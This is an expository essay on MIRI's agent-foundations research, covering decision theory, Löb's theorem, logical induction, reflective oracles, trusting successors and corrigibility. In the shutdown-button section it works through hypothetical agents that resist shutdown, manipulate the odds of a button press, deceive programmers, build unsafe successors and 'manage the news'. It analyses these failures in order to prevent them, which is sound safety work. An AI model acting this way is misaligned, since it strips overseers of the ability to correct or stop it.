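The main example in "Embedded Agency", the five-and-ten problem, has no opponent. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The difficulty comes from the agent's knowledge of itself. Suppose it has already worked out that it will take the ten. To evaluate taking the five, it would normally use the probability of each outcome *B* given the action *A*, which is *P*(*A* and *B*) divided by *P*(*A*). Since the agent is certain that it won't take the five, both probabilities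 are 0 and their ratio is undefined.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse and reach a definite but harmful answer, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. One can encode proofs as numbers, so some sentences of PA are about what PA can prove. Let □*P* be the sentence "*P* has a proof in PA", and let PA ⊢ *P* mean that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is then:

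$$\text{If } \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash P$$

The condition in brackets means that if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. PA can prove this only about sentences that it can prove anyway, even though the condition amounts to saying that PA's proofs are reliable. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that if *P* is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

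Demski and Garrabrant used two short programs to show how this affects the five-and-ten problem. The universe *U* outputs 10 if the agent *A* outputs 10, and 5 if *A* outputs 5. Each program can refer to the other's source code. The agent spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

$$(A = 5 \to U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \to U = y)$$

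If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems safe, because taking the five is never worth more. But let *P* be the sentence with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, meaning that the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth nothing:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, so it takes the five.
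2. The universe then outputs 5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can verify this from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof.
6. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.

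Every step is valid, and *P* is true. The agent takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would get it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant called this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching for a long time.

Demski and Garrabrant considered several repairs. The agent could search for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds. In this simple universe it would take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But a spurious proof can be short too, and as the universe becomes harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does. The agent could instead allow for some uncertainty about its own behaviour. If it always goes left, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, then going right has a well-defined value,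 but that value assumes the agent is malfunctioning.

Another repair is ε-exploration, or occasional random action, which works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Even then, the agent may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would refuse to hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. If hired, the agent would learn from its random thefts that stealing is profitable.

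### Programs that read each other

There has been more progress on the exact copy than on the two bills because of Löb's theorem. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Fallenstein and others studied programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so it defects against a copy formatted differently. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate.

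Levine explains why two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* has a proof, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so *P* is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem *P* has a proof. The argument has the same form as the one that costs the other agent five dollars. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that PA proves only true statements about the programs.

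Soares and Fallenstein cited this work in the agenda as a reason for optimism. It answers their question about programming languages, because FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent's behaviour instead of comparing code. The work doesn't help with an opponent that matches FairBot only 98% of the time, since nobody can prove that such an opponent will cooperate. It also avoids logical counterfactuals without explaining them, because FairBot never calculates what would happen if it acted differently.

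The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch extended the argument to programs that stop after checking all proofs up to length *k*, which cooperate once *k* is large enough. Levine lists the required size of *k* as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of these bounded programs in the proof-checking language Lean 4. It also solves an open problem by proving what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. This result still doesn't define what a logical counterfactual is.

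The first view fits this problem well. Even the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant credited to Fallenstein (2013), predates the agenda. Both examples require supposing that a fixed algorithm does something other than what it does. In one, the supposition has consequences for another program, and in the other, it conflicts with what the agent knows about itself.

The conditions for a solution changed a little. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formula that identifies the best action from a description of the agent, its environment and its preferences. Demski and Garrabrant observed that anyone who writes a decision problem in this way has already cut the agent out of the world and left a hole for it, "which is most of the work", and that the agent has to do that work from inside the world. The change is smaller than it was for naturalized induction, because Soares and Fallenstein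 had already required the procedure to work where there is no clear line between agent and environment.

### Logical updatelessness

Demski and Garrabrant added one named problem to this topic, logical updatelessness, which concerns agents that do best by ignoring some of what they have learned. They introduced the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*<sup>2</sup> dollars. Bob loses *p*<sup>2</sup> if the card is low and (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> if it is high.

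Bob does best by reporting his true belief. If he assigns probability *q* to the card being high, his expected loss is (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Alice wants *p* to be as low as possible. Bob can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing, while if she hides it Bob has to guess. Showing the card looks better. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high:

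| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | 0 | 1 dollar | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to hiding the card, but after she has seen a low card, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever would have seemed wisest before it learned anything, so it keeps such commitments even if it never made them explicitly.

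This requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation, and choosing a whole policy is much harder than choosing an action. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, policies. The earlier self has to choose among all of them with less information than the later self, which only has to choose between two actions.

Uncertainty about mathematics adds a further difficulty. Suppose the card is high if some distant digit of π is even, and neither player has calculated that digit yet. Alice would again want to commit to secrecy before calculating it. But an ideal Bayesian is never uncertain about the digit, because it assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth from the start. An updateless agent would have to return to a state in which it knew less mathematics, which requires a theory of such states. Demski and Garrabrant left that problem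 open.

Only the name of this problem is really new. Soares and Fallenstein had already praised updateless decision theory in 2014 and treated logical uncertainty as a separate topic, and logical updatelessness is the problem of combining the two. The card game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from 2009. MIRI listed updatelessness as a central problem of decision theory in March 2018, some months before the restatement.

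### Logical uncertainty: the request for a prior

Soares and Fallenstein explained logical uncertainty with a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that here drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner might not know which machine is in the box, or it might know exactly how the machine is built but be unable to work out which chute the ball will take. Standard probability theory describes only the first kind of ignorance, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from any statement, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

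The 2014 agenda divided the problem in two. The first part was to let the reasoner consider "impossible possibilities", which are ways of assigning true and false to sentences that haven't yet led to a contradiction. The reasoner would discard each one as soon as it did. The second part was to find a satisfactory prior over logical sentences that a limited reasoner could start with in rough form and refine over time. Marcus Hutter and others had proposed an attractive prior in 2013, but Demski and a colleague proved the same year that no program can approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed other priors, which Soares and Fallenstein did not find fully satisfactory. Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew which properties such a prior should have.

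### The logical induction criterion

Two years later Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, answered a somewhat different question. They asked how a reasoner's probabilities should change as it thinks, and they expressed the answer as a condition on a stock market with three parts:

- The deductive process supplies proved sentences. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters.
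- The market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence on each day. A share pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.
- A trader is a method for placing orders in response to the prices so far. It has to produce its strategy for day *n* in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

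A trader exploits the market if it has unlimited possible gains but limited possible losses. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is still compatible with what the deductive process has supplied. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never more than $4.50 down. After 100 days it has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing, so this market fails the test. A trader can also profit without learning whether a particular sentence is true. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares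 are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either sentence individually.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. The program combines the traders into one large trader, with a budget for each. Every day it looks for prices that limit the combined trader's gain to at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain over all days is less than 1 dollar. Such prices always exist because the orders are continuous. Without that condition, a sentence meaning "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because it would be true and worth buying below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or above. With continuous traders, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents.

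In one sense this supplies the prior that MIRI asked for in its 2014 agenda. A logical inductor's prices converge, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution over all the ways of completing the theory. The limit is neither 0 nor 1 for any sentence that the theory leaves undecided, and a program can approximate it. But Demski's earlier algorithm also had a consistent limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues thought the main advance was that a logical inductor's beliefs become reasonable in good time. The standard therefore moved from where beliefs begin and end to how they improve in between. For example, if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but nobody can prove this in general, a logical inductor learns the pattern. By day *n* it is confident that the *n*th output will be one of those numbers, however long the program takes to run. If the digits of π are hard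 to predict, it learns to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their solution partial and listed what remained:

- The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can compute how long its beliefs take to become accurate.
- There is no way to direct its attention to one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.
- It finds new theories only by trying every efficient method of detecting patterns, so it sheds little light on how a scientist invents a theory that explains old evidence.
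- It gives no guarantee of sensible answers about impossible suppositions. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, anything at all follows from that supposition.

The last item is a logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein had expected a theory of counterfactuals to need a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction doesn't refute this, but it shows that researchers can make a lot of progress on logical uncertainty and still have no theory of counterfactuals.

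### Realizability and the loss bound

In the restatement, logical uncertainty became one of the problems of embedded world-models, next to realizability. Demski and Garrabrant gave the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor in a form that covers any prior. If π(*h*) is the prior probability of a hypothesis *h*, and *e* is the evidence, then:

$$\log\frac{1}{P(e)} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{P(e \mid h)} + \log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

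The left side is the Bayesian's total loss on the evidence, which exceeds *h*'s by at most log 1/π(*h*). If *h* started with probability 1/8, the difference is at most 3 bits.

This bound covers only predictions. The known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among its hypotheses. One result is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from AIXI's prior, which is nearly true by definition. The other is that a variant with some randomness in its actions eventually does as well as possible.

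Realizability fails in principle for mathematics, because no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A reasoner that starts with a computable prior and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to converge on. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that its beliefs swing wildly unless someone restricts the subject and designs the prior carefully. This is a serious problem for the 2014 plan to start with a rough prior and discard whatever turns out to be inconsistent.

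*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) makes the obstacle more precise with a proof that no computable function can assign probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic while satisfying Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's well-known axioms. The paper attributes the impossibility to one axiom, the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of a general claim to equal the limit of the probabilities that its first *n* cases all hold. Logical inductors don't satisfy this condition. If an inductor learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), the probability it assigns to there being no proof of a contradiction of a given length approaches 1 for every length, but the probability it assigns to PA being consistent does not.

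### Reflective oracles

Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, is harder still to satisfy when several agents share a world. This assumption may be unrealistic in most machine learning, but in a game it can be contradictory. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each predicted the other's move and played to beat it, at least one prediction would be wrong. Game theorists resolve this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, each player picks each move with probability 1/3. But this solution assumes that the players already know each other's strategies. A learning agent needs a prior that gives some weight to the other players' real strategies, even though those players are reasoning about the agent in turn. Finding such a prior is the grain of truth problem.

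Ordinary programs can't solve this problem by simulating one another, because each simulation would contain another, without end. Turing studied machines that consult an oracle, an imaginary source of answers that no program can compute. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about machines without an oracle, but questions about machines that use it require a stronger oracle, and so on forever. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano replaced this hierarchy with the reflective oracle, which can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle.

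The oracle takes questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" A machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would then make the oracle wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that borderline case the rules allow a random answer, so there is no contradiction. Logical induction handles paradoxical sentences in a similar way, because the price of such a sentence settles so close to the critical value that traders can't tell which side it will fall on.

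Demski and Garrabrant regarded reflective oracles as a very general solution to the grain of truth problem and referred readers to a 2016 paper by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 version did not fully and correctly state or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the set, and a program can approximate all of it with guesses that eventually settle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the result to embedded agents and solves the problem with and without reflective oracles. The agents with oracles can plan over an infinite future, while the others look only a fixed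 number of steps ahead.

Agents that use reflective oracles have unlimited computing power, so they know every consequence of their beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant therefore treated logical uncertainty as a further problem.

### Whether the new heading changed the problem

Embedded Agency moved logical uncertainty under world-models, which made explicit that a theory about sentences of arithmetic would not be enough. Demski and Garrabrant compared probability to a set of scales, from which an observation removes the weight of any world that conflicts with it. A reasoner that hasn't worked out what a hypothesis implies doesn't know which side of the scales to put it on. A scientist has the same difficulty with any theory whose predictions are too complicated to calculate, so ordinary learning from observation also involves logical uncertainty.

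Soares and Fallenstein would have agreed, since they had written that an agent inside its environment always reasons under logical uncertainty and had called probabilities for logical sentences only "a useful starting point". But their two technical problems covered only that starting point. A perfect prior over logical sentences would have completely solved one of their 2014 problems, but only part of the corresponding problem in 2018.

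The larger change came from logical induction in 2016, which led researchers to look for a good process of reasoning instead of a prior. This would have happened however the problem was classified. Demski and Garrabrant called logical induction "an early attempt" at a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory for mathematical uncertainty. So the conditions for solving this problem changed, but mostly because researchers had made progress on it.

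### Trusting a more intelligent successor

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might not build a superintelligent system directly, but might instead build a simpler one that improves itself or designs a successor. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about the second. Program verification might ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that has to command a whole war would be a different task. If the first system could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be more intelligent. The first system must therefore reason about its successor in general terms, which is called Vingean reflection.

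Demski and Garrabrant asked for the same thing in 2018 and gave an everyday example. Someone who drives to a new city plans the route but not each step, and trusts their later self to handle the details. Standard decision theory can't describe this kind of trust because it assumes agents know all the consequences of what they know. Such an agent can trust its future self to act rationally only if it already knows what that self will do.

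Soares and Fallenstein suggested studying the problem first in formal logic, because people already use formal methods where they need extreme reliability, as with autopilot software. This leads to the Löbian obstacle:

1. A parent agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe.
2. It can't examine each action in advance. It knows only that the successor will act when it has proved, in PA, that the action is safe.
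3. The parent therefore needs to know that if PA proves an action safe, the action is safe. This is □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "the action is safe".
4. If the parent also reasons in PA, then by Löb's theorem it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself.

If the parent could prove the third statement for every action, it could prove every action safe, including dangerous ones. The parent can trust a successor that uses a sufficiently weaker proof system, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

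An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that it needn't press the button, because tomorrow's agent will make sure it gets pressed. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant presented this problem, called the procrastination paradox, alongside the Löbian obstacle as the two dangers that a solution has to avoid. In their account, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason may put a task off forever. Soares and Fallenstein described the same difficulty in their section on Vingean reflection but named only the Löbian obstacle, so the 2018 statement is more complete.

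The main advance in between was again logical induction. For a sentence φ and a probability *p*, Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem that they summarised roughly as:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

A logical inductor treats its later confidence as evidence. Even if it now gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ conditional on later giving φ more than 95% is at least about 95%. Paradoxical sentences are a sensible exception. If φ means "I will later give φ less than 50%", then later confidence in φ would make it false, and the inductor's conditional probability can reflect this.

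A logical inductor also learns to trust systems of proof, even ones stronger than its own. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, an inductor over PA comes to expect that ZFC will not produce a contradiction within any specified length of proof. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because it gains confidence from experience instead of requiring a proof. Soares and Fallenstein had expected practical agents to rely on logical uncertainty eventually, but warned that many of the obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics. The self-trust theorem shows that some of these obstacles can be overcome.

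The theorem doesn't solve Vingean reflection, because it concerns one reasoner's later beliefs about a given sentence, not what a different and more capable agent will do. It also holds only approximately and in the long run, whereas an agent about to approve its own successor would need assurance in that particular case. Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open and wrote that the existing results applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop once a result is good enough.

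### Why self-trust became a matter of delegation

Demski and Garrabrant justified moving Vingean reflection from reliable design to robust delegation on the grounds that an embedded agent's future self is simply another part of its environment. There is therefore no deep difference between building a successor that shares the agent's goals and keeping the agent's own goals the same over time.

They also had a reason that connects self-trust to world-models. The standard argument for Bayesian updating is that an agent that updates in any other way will act on Monday against its own actions on Tuesday. An agent smaller than its world can't do Bayesian updating, because it has to think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered. It therefore loses the usual guarantee that it will keep acting as one agent with one set of plans, and it has to establish trust between its earlier and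 later selves in some other way.

The new heading has little effect on the problem itself, which Soares and Fallenstein had already introduced with a case of delegation, a system that builds its own successor. It does change which results count as related. A researcher who would have looked to logic for help under the old heading would now also ask how the successor comes to know what its maker wants, which a proof of sound reasoning doesn't answer.

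The closest recent result is also from Wyeth and colleagues, who used reflective oracles to build an agent that predicts its future actions, holds consistent beliefs about its policy and chooses without explicit planning. The result shows that an agent's beliefs about itself need not lead to contradiction. But this agent reasons about a policy as powerful as its own, while Vingean reflection requires an agent to trust something more intelligent than itself.

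## Error tolerance and value specification: what was merged and what was dropped

Robust delegation also had to include most of error tolerance and value specification, the two 2014 headings that disappeared. These headings provide the best evidence for the view that the set of problems changed, because five of their seven problems are missing from the 2018 lists. Whether those five were dropped depends on what each one involved and whether robust delegation covers it.

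### The shutdown button

Programmers can correct an ordinary program by stopping it and editing its code. A much more capable system might be able to prevent this. It would have an incentive to protect its goals even if it had correctly identified them as a mistake, because it would evaluate any change by its current goals.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

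- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, which means that any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

Penalising deception would not be enough, because the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers and would look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They thought a well-designed system would never search for ways to mislead its programmers.

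They also rejected the idea of leaving the agent uncertain about its goal so that it has to learn from people. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

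To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function *U<sub>N</sub>*, which may be flawed, and a second function *U<sub>S</sub>* that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent:

1. shuts down after a press;
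2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to cause one;
4. builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious combination uses *U<sub>N</sub>* if nobody presses the button and *U<sub>S</sub>* if somebody does. Suppose a factory robot earns 10 points for a normal day's work. It can give up 1 point to distract its programmers, which makes a button press less likely, or to alarm them, which makes one more likely. The table gives the expected value of each action when the reward for shutting down is 1 point, when it is 100 points, and when a correction adjusts the reward.

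| Action | Chance of a press | Value without a press | Reward of 1 | Reward of 100 | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 5.5 | 55 | **10** |
| Distract the programmers | 10% | 9 | **8.2** | 18.1 | 9 |
| Alarm the programmers | 90% | 9 | 1.8 | **90.9** | 9 |

With a reward of 1, the robot does best by distracting its programmers, and with a reward of 100 it does best by alarming them. A fixed reward of 10 would work, but only while the number of points the robot could otherwise earn stays the same. If it found a way to earn 1,000 points, it would again have an incentive to prevent a press.

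Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a reward that adjusts itself. According to LessWrong's entry on *utility indifference*, his report was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues used a variation on it. They combined *U<sub>N</sub>* and *U<sub>S</sub>* into one function *U*, with a correction *f* that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

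$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{without a press} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{after a press} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The correction *f* is the score the agent would have expected without a press, minus the score it expects from shutting down. If the robot works normally and the reward for shutting down is 1, *f* is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10 points, the same as no press. If the robot distracts its programmers, *f* is 8 and it gets 9 points with or without a press. The robot therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, and it works normally. It also shuts down after a press, because *f* no longer depends on what it does, and shutting down gives it 10 points while carrying on gives it only 9.

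### What the correction leaves unsolved

This function meets the first requirement but fails the fourth. Suppose the robot has to write software for heavy machinery. Software that lets the machinery obey a shutdown command lowers the robot's score for normal work from 10 to 9.9. Without such software, pressing the shutdown button would cause an accident that scores −1,000 under *U<sub>S</sub>*. The correction is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 with the safe software and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 without it. The total score is therefore 9.9 with the safe software and 10 with the dangerous software, so the robot writes the dangerous software.

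Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the accident. The correction compensates the agent for any harm that a press would cause, so the agent never gives up anything to avoid that harm. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines the problem partly as making the agent want to preserve the switch, so the function is not a solution by that standard.

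The function also gives the agent an incentive to manage the news. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so building the arm raises the agent's expected value to 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

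A robot that couldn't reach its own button could get the same result by committing itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button. This violates the third requirement. The robot would also gain by removing anything that causes a press after good luck, which violates the second.

Soares and colleagues thought that a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the incentive to manage the news, so part of error tolerance already depended on decision theory before 2018. The failure to preserve the button looked harder to fix. The fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth, because an agent that pursues only its normal goal before the button is pressed will not sacrifice progress on that goal to remain stoppable. Nobody could say how much progress it should sacrifice. An agent that put remaining stoppable above everything else might use up valuable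 resources by repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Even *U<sub>S</sub>* is hard to define. An agent constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its cranes at once, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open and that a solution might not involve maximising utility.

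### Low impact

Domesticity takes a different approach to error, limiting the agent's effect on the world so that a flaw in its goal should do little harm. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the agent also affects the world through its programmers, since its behaviour influences their actions, which have unpredictable consequences.

In their 2016 agenda on machine learning, Taylor and colleagues discussed Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's suggestion for measuring impact. The system predicts a few important features of the world twice, once assuming it carries out its plan and once assuming it does nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions.

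This is difficult because people want some large effects. A system that builds a house for someone, for example, might reduce its penalty by keeping the owner out, since living there would change the owner's career and the local economy. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal. But this would also exempt the house's later collapse if the design were bad, and it would not exempt spending money on materials, which is acceptable but not a result of the finished house. They therefore thought that the system would also need to ask people about possible effects.

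### Learning what people want

The remaining problems concern what the agent's goal should be. Nobody can write a rule that recognises every picture of a cat, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a system could learn human values similarly, but they expected any set of examples to leave important questions open. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy. An agent that learned this rule might build large numbers of smiling mechanical figures.

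**Ambiguity identification** is the problem of detecting such gaps and asking about them. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with a parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the photographs are in sunshine and all the American ones are under cloud, so the network learns to measure brightness. A better system would detect that it had never seen an American tank in sunshine and ask how to label one.

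A method from 2008 called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows", does roughly this. It keeps every hypothesis that still fits the examples and answers only when they all agree. For a bright photograph of an American tank, the hypothesis about tank types and the hypothesis about brightness give different answers, so the system refers the photograph to a person. Under certain conditions, it makes no serious mistakes and needs a person's help only a limited number of times.

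One of those conditions is realizability, which means that at least one of the hypotheses is correct. If none is, they may all agree on a wrong answer. An embedded agent can't rely on having a correct hypothesis, so the 2018 account of embedded world-models gives a reason to doubt this method. Taylor and colleagues had already called for versions of the method that don't assume realizability.

**Operator modelling** lets the agent use its intelligence to work out what people mean. An agent needs little knowledge of psychology to guess that people care more about whether the figures are human than about whether there is a breeze. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to be able to extract preferences from a model of its operator, even as the model became more accurate and eventually represented the operator as part of the larger world. They considered inverse reinforcement learning a good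 start, although it assumes that people act to maximise some reward. Taylor and colleagues objected that people are often irrational, ill-informed and immoral.

**Normative uncertainty** is about questions that the operators can't answer, such as what they would want if they were better people. Soares and Fallenstein referred readers to William MacAskill's 2014 work, which treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. Suppose an agent has 80% confidence in a moral theory that gives an action a value of +1, and 20% confidence in one that gives it −10. The expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent should not take the action. This assumes that both theories' values can be measured on the same scale.

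The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested having the system work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. This would not make the system corrigible because, as Soares and Fallenstein noted, an agent with a method for handling moral uncertainty would still resist changes to that method.

### The case for treating delegation as one problem

Demski and Garrabrant extended their argument about future selves and successors to a person who builds an AI, and called it dualistic to treat the three cases as separate problems. In all three, the original agent may not understand its goals well enough to write them down, and it needs a successor that can act on knowledge the original agent lacks. Demski and Garrabrant compared the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that has to keep its purpose over time.

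This explains why the cases look alike, but it does not show that one solution would work for all of them. Even if a person could trust a machine's reasoning as a logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs under the self-trust theorem, the person would only expect the machine to be good at achieving its goal, which is reassuring only if the goal is right. Unlike an agent with an explicit utility function, a person has no such function to copy into the machine, so a solution for self-trust would leave out the hardest part of the human case, which is giving the machine the right goal.

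Solving self-trust could even make correction harder. Safe self-improvement is meant to preserve an agent's goals through every change. If its makers gave it a flawed goal, the flaw survives too, and the agent still has the motive to protect its goal that makes correction difficult.

The case for the merger is stronger if one starts from corrigibility. A corrigible machine has to build only corrigible successors, a requirement that utility indifference failed to meet. A full solution to the shutdown problem would therefore solve part of the problem of delegation between machines. Demski and Garrabrant were also right that an agent which keeps learning for years may become unsure what its original goal meant, so uncertainty about goals isn't limited to the human case. But they acknowledged that building another agent raises the problem of giving it the right values "more directly" than relying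 on one's future self does.

"Embedded Agency" also changed the question about corrigibility. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked what kind of reasoning could reflect an agent's awareness that it may be dangerously flawed. In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant asked how one agent can get a more capable successor to allow or help with changes. The new question covers more kinds of agent but is less specific about how the successor should think. "Embedded Agency" gives corrigibility one entry in a list, refers readers to the 2015 paper and adds no new approach to the shutdown problem. It discusses Vingean reflection, Goodhart's law and ways of referring to values in detail instead.

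### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In the 2018 restatement, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns the relationship between a proxy, which an agent can measure and optimise, and the goal its makers care about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four ways for it to break down:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. A team that picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed, even though height helps.
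- **Extremal:** the proxy works in the ordinary range and fails far outside it. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain, and a teacher who alters test scores doesn't improve anyone's learning.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

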